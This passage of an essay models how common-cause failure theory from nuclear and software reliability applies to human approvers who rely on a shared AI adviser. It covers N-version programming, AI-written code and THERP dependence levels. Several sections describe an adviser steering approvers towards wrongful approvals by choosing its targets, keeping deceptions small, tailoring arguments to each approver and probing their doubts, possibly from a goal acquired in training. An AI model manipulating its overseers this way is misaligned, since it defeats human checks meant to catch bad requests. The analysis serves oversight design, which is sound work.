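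Vesely's binomial failure rate model of 1977 starts from the shared cause instead. Shocks, such as power surges, hit the whole group at random times, and each part then has a fixed chance of failing, independently of the others. If that chance is one half and there are three pumps, a shock disables all three one time in eight, exactly two three times in eight, and none one time in eight. This needs fewer numbers than the alpha-factor model, which is helpful when records are thin. On the other hand, the pattern of failures has to fit a binomial distribution, and a flood that drowns everything in the room does not. Analysts can add a separate "lethal" shock for events of that kind. (An adviser who misleads each approver only some of the time would act like one of Vesely's ordinary shocks.)

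### Faults that every copy has from the start

Unlike worn bearings and wrong seals, which affect parts that were sound when they left the factory, a design fault is present in every copy from the first day. If the drawings for a pump specify a seal that melts at a temperature the pump will reach, a second factory working from the same drawings will make pumps with the same weakness. Buying the duplicate from another manufacturer helps only if that manufacturer uses a different design.

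Software is the extreme case because programs do not wear out and all their faults are design faults. Three computers running the same program will give the same wrong answer, and a system that takes the majority answer will accept it.

N-version programming, which dates from 1978, was an attempt to prevent failures with a shared cause. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, all the programs run at once, and the system acts on the majority's output. By the mid-1980s engineers were using two versions in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg. For safety, if the two versions disagreed, the Airbus controls disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures, while the Swedish signals turned red.

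Supporters hoped that separately written programs would be very unlikely to contain the same fault. Engineers could then test two programs by running both and looking for disagreements, without working out the right answers. Each program could also be less reliable than a program used alone would have to be. One proposal was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

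These hopes depended on separately written programs failing independently, which nobody had properly tested. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, then tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program for the same simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

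Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They answered questions by email and sent everyone the answer if a question exposed a flaw in the specification. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random inputs and compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

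Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs. The excess was 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 that Knight and Leveson had set as enough to reject independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

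Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. Out of a million inputs, one program from Virginia failed on 2,297 and one from California on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two inputs, but they did so on 325. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had found when they wrote the paper involved programs from both universities.

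Some of the faults were mathematical errors that are easy to make. A programmer can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. The angle is zero if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but gives different answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. These four programs rarely failed on the same input, however, so programs with the same fault did not always fail together.

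About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students had mostly agreed on which parts were hardest. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch individual slips, leaving faults that come from shared misconceptions.

### The dispute

Some advocates of N-version programming published criticisms of the result. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. They had been cautious in the original paper, writing that their result "does not mean that N-version programming does not work", only that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts. But they did advise against relying on the technique in systems where failure could endanger lives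 until more evidence was available.

They also anticipated several objections. The programmers were students, and only a few had more than two years' experience outside their degrees. But the most experienced one, who had worked on real-time systems at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, but engineers would probably duplicate only small, critical pieces of a system. A million random inputs may seem artificial, but if a radar encountered an unusual event every ten minutes, a million events would take about twenty years. They acknowledged that they had tested only one problem and could not answer that objection.

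Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA raised a problem for both sides. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems need, because failures are too rare for testing to measure. They also find the arguments for independence too weak to accept it as an axiom. Tests therefore cannot check the claim that two programs will almost never fail together, on which supporters had based the largest gains.

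### Why some inputs are hard for everyone

In January 1985, a year before Knight and Leveson's paper, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why separately written programs should be expected to fail together. Their argument holds even if the programmers have nothing in common except the problem.

Imagine all the programmers who might have received the job, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on the input x. For an easy input θ(x) is close to zero, and for a hard one it may be large. Now pick two programmers at random. Because the choices are independent, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). To find how often both fail overall, average this over all the inputs the system will meet:

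P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = q² + Var(θ)

Here q, the average of θ(x), is the chance that a single program fails, and Var(θ), the variance of θ(x), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities gives only q². The variance is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

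Suppose 80% of inputs are so easy that no programmer gets them wrong, and half of all programmers get each of the remaining 20% wrong. The average program then fails on 10% of inputs. Two programs fail together on an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of inputs, five times the 1% expected if their failures were independent. This is true even if the two programmers have never met or read the same textbook. The hard inputs are the shared cause, like the superb forgery that both accountants approve.

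A low failure rate is not evidence that programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which programs are right 99.98% of the time and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. To make a majority vote fail on less than one in a billion inputs, a designer would need five versions if failures were independent, but needs seventeen with this modest variation in difficulty between inputs.

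Adding versions can even do harm. If 60% of programmers would write a version that fails on a certain input, a majority of a large group of versions will almost certainly fail on it, whereas a single version has a 40% chance of being right. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting beats a single version on average if no input causes more than half of programmers' versions to fail. When some inputs do, adding versions cannot bring the failure rate below a floor set by those inputs.

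The result is an average over all possible pairs. A particular pair may have no failures in common, as was true of many pairs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The argument also assumes that both programmers come from one population. Littlewood and Miller later argued that teams using different methods might do better, because the inputs that are hard with one method may be easy with another. A covariance would then replace the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. It measures how far the inputs that are hard with one method are also hard with the other, and it can be negative. Deliberately using different methods may therefore reduce shared failures in a way that separating the teams alone does not.

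### Repetitions with AI-written code

Writing three versions of a program costs about three times as much as writing one, so for a long time only a few safety-critical fields used N-version programming. Language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have started to experiment with it again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI models in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each model for one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

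Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The main cause was again a geometry error. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them if the points lie almost in a line. Programs in all three languages, built with tools from different companies, made this mistake.

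Taking a majority vote of three programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with AI-written code. But one program failed 10,469 times and raised the average for single programs. Without it, that average would be about 173, so the improvement is less impressive than it first appears.

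Voting removes errors that only one program in a trio makes, and what remains looks like a common-cause failure. The published counts are consistent with about eighteen of the programs all failing on the same 419 inputs, so that any trio containing at least two of them fails on all 419.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought none of their students' common faults came from ambiguity. The circle mistake seems to fit Knight and Leveson's explanation better, since it is an error of geometry. Ron and colleagues also tested only one problem, with one attempt per model and language. The specification has been public for decades and the models' training data overlap, so it is hard to tell whether the models found the same inputs difficult or learned from the same flawed solutions.

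*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. The researchers left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then compared the gain from majority voting with the gain it would have produced if the programs had failed independently.

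On average, 88% of the remaining programs were fully correct. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting produced about a quarter of that gain. Mixing models helped far more than mixing languages, and asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% with three programs and 69% with five of the gain expected under independence.

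Programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault. For one problem about paths on a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, most of which came from the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were laid out. Someone who looked only at the failures would have overestimated how much the programs differed.

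No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, was right 97% of the time. Adding a second version that is worse than the first and shares many of its faults can make a system less reliable. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, partly because of the expense. Among those tested, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

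## Does common-cause reasoning carry over to people who have been persuaded?

Reactors depend on operators as well as pumps, so nuclear engineers have also had to estimate how often people fail together. One of the most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Sandia. Swain and Guttmann described it in the 1980 draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final edition was published in 1983.

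THERP deals with mistakes such as forgetting to reopen a valve after a test. Nobody is trying to cause those mistakes, whereas an AI adviser may steer an approver towards a wrongful approval, either by accident or because somebody wants it to.

### Five levels of dependence

THERP starts with p, the probability that a person fails when working alone, and adjusts it for the case where the person before them has already failed. The degree of dependence, a, sets the size of the adjustment:

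P(second fails, given that the first has) = a + (1 − a)p

The second person fails with the usual probability p if a = 0 and is certain to fail if a = 1. Swain and Guttmann chose three levels in between. The table shows the results for two approvers who must both consent, with p = 0.1.

| Level of dependence | a | Second approver fails, given that the first has | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
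| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

High dependence gives the same 55 joint failures in 1,000 as a pairwise correlation of 0.5 because a in the formula equals the correlation ρ. Multiplying the formula by p gives a joint failure probability of p² + a × p(1 − p), and substituting that into the definition of ρ gives ρ = a. The beta-factor model, which splits failures into shared and individual ones, gives almost the same result for two people, 52.5 in 1,000 with β = 0.5.

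The two models give different results once there are more than two approvers. THERP makes each person's failure depend only on the person immediately before, so with high dependence a third approver cuts the joint failure probability from 0.055 to 0.030, and a fourth cuts it to 0.017. In the beta-factor model, the joint probability can never fall below 0.05, because the shared cause affects every approver. A shared adviser does too, so the beta-factor model seems the better fit. Swain and Guttmann admitted that THERP's simplification was not entirely valid, but thought a more exact version pointless when the basic error rates were so uncertain.

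They offered no fixed rules for choosing a level of dependence. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or space, and when two people are similar in status, training and responsibility. An analyst who hesitates between two levels should choose the higher one.

Their example of a tax return shows how much the choice depends on where the second check gets its information. If a man gives a tax firm a false but believable list of expenses, the firm will not notice, because it has no other information. Its failure is completely dependent on his. If he does the return himself and adds up a column twice from top to bottom, dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding from the bottom the second time makes it low, but not zero, because he can misread a 3 as an 8 in either direction. By the next day he will have forgotten his arithmetic and can check it afresh, but he will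 probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again.

Approvers who see only the adviser's briefing are in the position of the tax firm.

Swain and Guttmann called their three middle values interim and said they had chosen them to give believable answers for work in nuclear plants. They had earlier tried spacing the levels roughly evenly, at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With that spacing, two tasks that each fail once in a hundred times would be about 26 times as likely to fail together under low dependence as under independence. With a = 1/20, they are about six times as likely, which seemed more reasonable to Swain and Guttmann. They told analysts to use real data wherever it existed, and hoped others would "verify our speculations".

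### An attempt to measure the levels

More than forty years later, engineers still use the same values. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these values have no documented technical basis, and they make a first attempt to estimate *a* from an experiment.

Yang and Park used records of student operators who followed a written procedure to raise a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Professionals had also used the simulator but rarely made mistakes on it. Yang and Park took pairs of actions from the procedure, counted how many students failed both, and solved the THERP formula for a. Across the eight pairs they list, a ranged from about 20% to 100%, above the 5% for low dependence and the 14% for moderate dependence.

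The numbers are tiny, so this is only weak evidence that THERP is too optimistic. Each pair involved 12 to 16 students, of whom one or two failed both actions. In one of the two pairs with an estimate of 100%, only one student failed the first action, and that student also failed the second. If that student had got the second action right, the estimate would have been zero. The eight pairs also may not be typical, because every listed pair has at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have had an estimate of zero.

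The estimates also depend on how often students would fail the second action if nothing had gone wrong before it. Yang and Park could not measure this, because earlier mistakes might have affected every action, so they assumed a standard rate of one in a thousand. In one pair, 53% of those who failed the first action failed the second, which gives a = 53%. But about a third of all the students failed that second action. If a third is the right baseline, a falls to about 30%. The true baseline is probably between these two rates, since some of those failures may have followed from earlier ones.

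Yang and Park also looked for features that raise or lower a. It was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different windows of the simulator. But it was 28 points higher when the actions called for different kinds of thinking, such as gathering information and then acting on it. This may be because the two actions were stages of one job. They call the analysis preliminary and are collecting more data.

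The main limitation in applying the experiment to approvers is that the same student performed both actions, and a student who misunderstands the reactor carries that misunderstanding to the next step. Two approvers are different people, and the experiment doesn't show how often a misunderstanding in one also occurs in the other.

### What a second checker adds

Ideally, we would measure how much a checker adds by recording how often the first person errs and how often the checker then misses the error. Swain and Guttmann noted that such data are usually unavailable and relied largely on their own judgment. They thought full independence between a worker and a checker was very unusual, and complete dependence was also unusual, but less so.

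Some of their figures for checking are discouraging. They estimated that when a supervisor tells an operator to reopen a valve and the operator forgets, the supervisor will wrongly believe the job is done 90% of the time. Operators forget a single spoken instruction only about once in a thousand times, so supervisors seldom check. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.0009, so close to the operator's error rate of 0.001 that they advised analysts to give the supervisor no credit.

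Checklists help only if people use them properly. One handbook estimates that an inspector who ticks each item while looking at it misses 1% of faults, while one who looks at several items and then ticks them all misses 10%. It assumes that half of inspectors work the second way, which some of its reviewers thought was still too optimistic. An approver who clears ten requests at the end of the day probably resembles the second inspector.

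SPAR-H, a simpler method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, builds in some of this scepticism. Under its rule for repeated checks, analysts must assume at least moderate dependence for the third error in a sequence and at least high dependence for the fourth, unless they document a compelling reason not to (Whaley and Kelly, 2012, *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*).

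Suppose an operator errs one time in ten and each of three checkers, working alone, would miss the error one time in ten. If the first checker is independent of the operator, an error occurs and goes uncaught 1% of the time. Under SPAR-H's minimum dependence levels, the second checker reduces this to 0.23% and the third to 0.13%. If all the checkers were independent, the figures would be 0.1% and 0.01%. The third checker therefore cuts the remaining risk by less than half, compared with nine tenths under full independence.

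These minimums use THERP's values, so their empirical basis is no better than THERP's. Whaley and Kelly also found that analysts were applying the rule too widely. The rule is meant for a checker who stands at the operator's shoulder, especially if the two know and trust each other and the checker has no form to fill in. They say its purpose is to make analysts question how rigorous the checking is.

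### Where the analogy holds

Whaley and Kelly trace dependence between people's errors to mindset, meaning a wrong understanding of the situation that persists from one decision to the next. An operator who has misdiagnosed a problem is more likely to make further mistakes because each later action follows from the diagnosis, whereas accidentally pressing the wrong button doesn't make another mistake more likely.

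Whaley and Kelly argue that separate crews and long gaps do not guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can share a mindset. New information from an alarm, a colleague or a fresh look after a restroom break can break the link between decisions, but only if it changes the person's mind. In their example, a shut-down reactor lost about 2,000 gallons of cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators noticed and stopped the leak within 17 minutes. If they had not believed that the water level was falling, the pumps would eventually have malfunctioned and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly argue that this would have forced the operators to think again, so the next decision should count as independent.

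Records of real incidents support the same conclusion. In *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007) use a database of human errors at nuclear plants to describe errors that happened years apart but were linked, often by a shared culture or mindset. They list a misleading instrument among the possible links, and they warn that a second checker who shares the operator's mindset is not truly independent.

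All of this fits the engineers' division of a shared failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. If an adviser wrongly treats a file without names as anonymous, that belief is the root cause, and the approvers' reliance on the adviser is the coupling factor. Putting the approvers in different buildings does not weaken the coupling, but giving one of them another source of information might. Adding more people of the same kind does little, as with the third identical pump. The tax firm could assign ten more accountants and still miss the false expenses.

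A newer method from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers a situation close to the shared briefing. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022), in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, treat a second failure as certain if both actions follow the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and there is no opportunity to recover in between. Recovery may be possible if there is enough time, the procedure includes a step for it, and someone outside the crew is available to notice the problem. An approval system that allows 24 hours for a vote provides the time, but it still needs a recovery step and an available outsider.

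Assuming certainty is probably too strong for approvers, who sometimes ignore a briefing. For less extreme cases, the method assigns 0.05 if the first failure leaves people with a biased picture and 0.3 if it leaves them with a wrong one. These values replace a in the THERP formula. With p = 0.1, the probability that two approvers both fail is then 0.0145 or 0.037. The analyst can disregard the link if several crews or varied signals could correct the picture.

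The human reliability methods are less helpful when two people never interact but work under the same bad conditions. Whaley and colleagues do not count two otherwise unrelated errors as dependent just because poor working practices contributed to both. SPAR-H raises each person's failure probability to account for the shared condition, then usually treats the two people as independent. This works for an analyst who knows the condition is present, but someone estimating the risk of future approvals doesn't know when the adviser will be wrong.

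The handbook already contains a solution to this, in an appendix by the Sandia statistician R. G. Easterling, who averages the joint failure probability over the possible conditions. Suppose the adviser gives misleading advice on one bad request in ten. Each approver wrongly approves 55% of those requests and 5% of the others, which makes p = 0.1 overall. If the two approvers decide separately each time, they both fail with probability

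0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325

This is more than three times the 0.01 expected if their failures were independent, and corresponds to a = 0.25. It would be a reasonable estimate for an adviser that goes wrong by accident, if its future errors resemble its past ones.

### A cause that chooses its targets

A flood is no more likely to come in a week when a pump is out for repair, but somebody who can steer the adviser can choose when it misleads. A goal that the adviser acquired in training might have the same effect. In the example above, an accidental error affects one bad request in ten. A dishonest applicant who controls the advice can make sure that his request is one of them, and both approvers then fail with probability 0.55², or about 0.30, which is nine times the rate in the organisation's records. The estimate of a = 0.25 may have been accurate for the past, but it described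 a mixture of good and bad advice that the applicant has no reason to reproduce.

A persuader can also keep the deception small. Swain and Guttmann discuss a technician who sets up his test equipment wrongly and then uses it to adjust three instruments. They estimate that he will misadjust all three without suspecting anything 10% of the time if the error is small, but only 0.1% of the time if it is large. A record of past accidental errors includes large ones, which people catch easily. A careful persuader would avoid those, so the dependence estimated from the whole record would be too low for the errors he does use.

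Engineers reduce shared failures by choosing parts with different weaknesses. This assumes that the cause will be the same for all of them. At the hospital from the earlier example, suppose that a legal argument for releasing the file would persuade the privacy lawyer 50% of the time and the security manager 10% of the time, and that a technical argument would do the reverse. Either argument, sent to both, wins two approvals 5% of the time. Sending each of them the argument that suits them wins two approvals 25% of the time. An organisation that had measured how they respond to the same misleading summary would have found a useful difference between them, and the tailored arguments would remove most of its value. (These figures are inventions, and only experiments on AI advice can say how large the effect is in practice.)

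The adviser can also see how each approver responds. An approver who asks a follow-up question about postcodes shows the adviser which doubt to address next. Suppose one attempt succeeds 10% of the time and the adviser can make five attempts with each approver. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, the adviser would win over one approver 41% of the time and both of two approvers 17% of the time, even if their decisions were independent. A calculation using the past value of p would put the chance of winning over both at 1%. That would be about seventeen times too low even if the past estimate of a, zero, were still correct, because p has risen from 10% to 41%. Someone who has rejected four arguments is probably harder to persuade than average, so 41% is likely to be too high.

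Under a two-of-three rule, someone trying to persuade the approvers can also give up on the one who resists and concentrate on the other two. A power surge that spares one pump does not hit the others harder as a result.

### People who can refuse and warn others

Repeated attempts are also risky for the persuader. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance of making the approver suspicious enough to stop listening. His overall chance of success is then at most a third, however many times he tries. Unlike a pump that survives a surge, an approver who resists an attempt can also learn from it and warn the other approvers.

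An approver who notices the manipulation can warn the others. If each approver independently has a 20% chance of noticing it and raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does so is 36% with two approvers, 49% with three and 67% with five. Adding people who use the same adviser can therefore give some protection against a persuader, whereas adding identical pumps gives almost none against a flood. The others must receive the warning before they vote and act on it, since one rejection does not block a request under the AWS system. The protection is also weaker if the approvers tend to miss the same signs.

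Warnings of this kind produce negative dependence, where one person's near miss makes the next person less likely to fail. Swain and Guttmann recognised this and mentioned rivalry between workers as a possible cause, but left negative dependence out of their model because people in nuclear plants usually cooperate. Yang and Park likewise replace any negative estimate of a with zero. An organisation that estimates a in this way will sometimes overstate the risk, because the estimate leaves out the effect of colleagues alerting one another.

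How much an approver gains by asking someone else depends on whom they ask. The reactor alarms in Whaley and Kelly's example worked because they came from the pumps, not from the operators who had misread the water level. The hospital's lawyer took her doubt to the adviser, but she would have done better to ask the person who compiled the file which columns it contains. She would also have had to take the answer seriously, because Whaley and Kelly point out that information has no effect on dependence if people rationalise it away.

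People also change with experience, so an estimate of a can become too high or too low depending on what has happened since. Swain and Guttmann observed that people often take extra care for a while after they discover an error, so an estimate from before a known deception would be too high for the following weeks. Months of good advice can make people less careful. The supervisors in Swain and Guttmann's handbook rarely checked because operators almost always did as they were told, and approvers may stop opening the original documents because the adviser's summaries have always been right. An estimate from the first month, when they still opened the originals, would be too low a year later.

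## How fast does the protection of added approvers shrink?

Two approvers with p = 0.1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.2 both wrongly approve the same request 28 times in 1,000, compared with 10 times if their failures were independent. With independent failures, each additional required approver cuts the joint failure probability to a tenth of its previous value. With a shared adviser, the reduction is smaller. How much smaller depends on the pairwise correlation and on whether the adviser fools everyone at once, makes everyone somewhat easier to fool, or leaves each approver a separate chance to resist.

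### A cause that fools everyone

In the common-shock model, something makes every approver fail on a fraction c of bad requests, however many approvers there are. At the hospital, it might be a summary that leaves out the postcodes on a day when nobody opens the application itself. On all other bad requests, each approver fails independently with probability q. So all n approvers fail if the shock occurs, or if it doesn't and each of them goes wrong for reasons of their own:

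P(all n fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

As in the beta-factor calculation for pumps, the second term shrinks with every approver, but the total never falls below c.

We can work out c and q from the two numbers that an organisation might have measured, p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2:

1. A single approver fails with probability 0.1, so c + (1 − c)q = 0.1.
2. By the definition of ρ, two approvers fail together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.028, so c + (1 − c)q² = 0.028.
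3. Subtracting each equation from 1 gives (1 − c)(1 − q) = 0.9 and (1 − c)(1 − q²) = 0.972.
4. Dividing the second of these by the first gives 1 + q = 1.08, so q = 0.08. Then 1 − c = 0.9/0.92, and c is about 0.0217.

In general, q = p(1 − ρ) and c = ρp/(1 − q). In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) derive an equivalent conversion for AI auditors that share components with the AI system they check.

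Out of 1,000 bad requests, about 22 get past every approver, and each approver individually lets through another 78. Two approvers together let through 28, three let through 22.2, and ten let through 21.7. The third approver therefore stops about six more requests, and all later approvers combined stop only half a request.

An approver whose failures are independent of the shock adds far more protection. Pairing her with any one of the others cuts joint failures to 10 in 1,000, less than half the rate that would remain with an unlimited number of approvers who share the adviser. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove more generally that one such reviewer, paired with a connected one, beats any number of connected ones whenever the product of the pair's individual failure probabilities is below c. They also warn that the model assumes zero correlation. People with no adviser in common still tend to find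 the same requests hard, as Eckhardt and Lee's programmers did, so 10 in 1,000 is a best case.

The floor does not depend much on the details of the shock. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a model in which, with probability ρ, all members of a group get the same result, right or wrong, and otherwise they err independently. This would fit approvers who do whatever the adviser recommends on one request in five and decide independently on the rest. The joint failure probability is then ρp + (1 − ρ)pⁿ, and its floor is 0.02 instead of 0.0217.

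### Gullibility that varies from request to request

In the model, a shock fools either all the approvers or none of them. Real persuasion is probably a matter of degree. One misleading summary might fool nearly all the approvers, another might fool half, and another hardly any.

Let h be the probability that an approver fails on a particular bad request. It is the same for every approver but differs between requests. The probability that all n approvers fail is then the average of hⁿ over all bad requests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's argument about hard inputs.

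We need to assume a distribution for h to calculate anything. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which makes the number of failures "beta-binomial" (unrelated to the beta factor). Two positive numbers, u and v, set the beta distribution's shape. The average of h is u/(u + v), and the pairwise correlation is 1/(u + v + 1). For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, this gives u = 0.4 and v = 3.6. Then h is below 5% on just over half of bad requests and above 50% on about 2% of them.

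The average of hⁿ turns out to be a product with one factor for each approver:

P(all n fail) = (0.4/4) × (1.4/5) × (2.4/6) × (3.4/7) × (4.4/8) × …

Each factor is the probability that the next approver fails, given that all the earlier ones have. This probability is 10% for the first approver, 28% for the second, 40% for the third, 49% for the fourth, 55% for the fifth and 72% for the tenth. It rises because each failure makes it more likely that the request is one of the persuasive ones.

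In this model, the probability of joint failure has no floor, because no request is certain to fool everybody. But it falls slowly, roughly as n to the power −3.6 for n approvers, whereas under independence each added approver would cut it by the same factor. Going from five approvers to ten cuts it by a factor of about 8, compared with 100,000 under independence. Going from ten to twenty cuts it by about 9, and no later doubling cuts it by much more than 12.

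### The same correlation, different risks

The table shows the probability that a bad request goes ahead under each model, with p = 0.1 throughout and ρ = 0.2 in the last two columns.

| Rule | Independent | Beta-binomial | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Three of three | 0.001 | 0.0112 | 0.0222 |
| Five of five | 0.00001 | 0.0030 | 0.0217 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.0616 | 0.0395 |
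| Three of five | 0.0086 | 0.0484 | 0.0262 |

The common-shock and beta-binomial models give identical results for any pair of approvers. But if all five approvers must consent, seven times as many bad requests pass under the common-shock model as under the beta-binomial. If only three of the five must consent, nearly twice as many pass under the beta-binomial as under the common-shock model.

The two-of-three rule shows why the order reverses. Each of the three pairs of approvers fails together on 28 requests in 1,000, for a total of 84. This total counts a request that fools all three approvers three times, so we subtract it twice. The common shock has 22.2 such requests, leaving 84 − 44.5 = 39.5 that fool at least two approvers. The beta-binomial has 11.2, leaving 61.6. Because the pair total is the same in both, fewer triple failures mean more requests that fool exactly two approvers,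 which is enough for approval under this rule.

Many models besides these two also fit. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, points out that individual probabilities and pairwise correlations do not determine how a whole group votes, and he calculates how much a majority's accuracy can vary. For three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, a majority may be right anywhere between 70% and 90% of the time. The figure for independent jurors, 84%, is within that range.

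For approvers with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the same method gives a failure probability between 0 and 0.028 for a three-of-three rule and between 0.028 and 0.084 for a two-of-three rule. The low end of the two-of-three range happens to equal the figure for independence. If the correlation were weaker, and every request that fooled two approvers also fooled the third, a two-of-three rule would let through fewer bad requests than it would with independent approvers. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) constructs a case of this kind, in which every pair is positively correlated but two-of-three voting is 96% reliable, compared with 87.5% under independence.

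The common shock model gives a cautious figure for a unanimous rule, but not for rules that need only some of the approvers. Ghanem and Al-Bander explain that, among models in which reviewers decide independently once the hidden cause is fixed, it puts the most weight on requests that fool every reviewer. They therefore treat its floor as an upper bound. They also say that telling the candidate models apart takes panels of at least three reviewers.

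One published panel is large enough for a rough comparison. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models classify the relation between two sentences on 1,000 items, and counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models were wrong about 32% of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items and all nine were right on 290. If we put the average error rate and correlation into the two models, they predict:

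| | All nine wrong | All nine right |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 51 | 290 |
| Beta-binomial | 47 | 288 |
| Common shock | 158 | 116 |

The beta-binomial fits remarkably well, even though it assumes, wrongly in this case, that all judges are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated. This is some reason to expect graded difficulty when AI models answer the same question separately. It is weaker evidence about people who have all read the same summary, because an omission from that summary seems much more like a shock.

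### When the adviser is pushing for approval

These figures all average over every kind of bad request, so they do not apply to someone who can choose when the adviser misleads. For that person, the relevant figure is how often approvers follow the adviser's misleading advice.

Susceptibility, s, is the probability that an approver gives way when the shared adviser pushes for a wrongful approval. Suppose s = 0.55, as in the earlier example of an adviser that misleads on one bad request in ten. If the approvers give way independently of each other, all n do so with probability sⁿ:

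| Approvers, all of whom must consent | Probability that a pushed request goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 0.050 |
| 11 | 0.0014 |
| 12 | 0.0008 |

Three approvers with independent failures would let through one bad request in 1,000. Against a push, it takes twelve approvers to do better than that. But approvers also refuse good requests, so a rule requiring twelve signatures would be almost unusable. If each approver independently refused one good request in ten, three approvers would block 27% of good requests and twelve would block 72%.

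Three approvers still give real protection, because a pushed request is blocked even if two of them fail. A push that would get past a single approver 55 times in 100 gets past all three only about 17 times. Each added person stops 45% of whatever got past the others, whether they are the second approver or the tenth. In the common-shock model, by contrast, a fourth person stops almost nothing. The difference is that a push raises everyone's chance of failing, but each person still decides independently. In this example, an auditor would find a correlation of 0.25 between approvers across all bad requests, but zero among the pushed requests alone.

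Under this model, lowering s protects more than adding approvers does. If training or better records halved s to 0.275, three approvers would let a pushed request through about 2% of the time. At s = 0.55, it would take seven approvers to get below that rate.

### When susceptibility is shared

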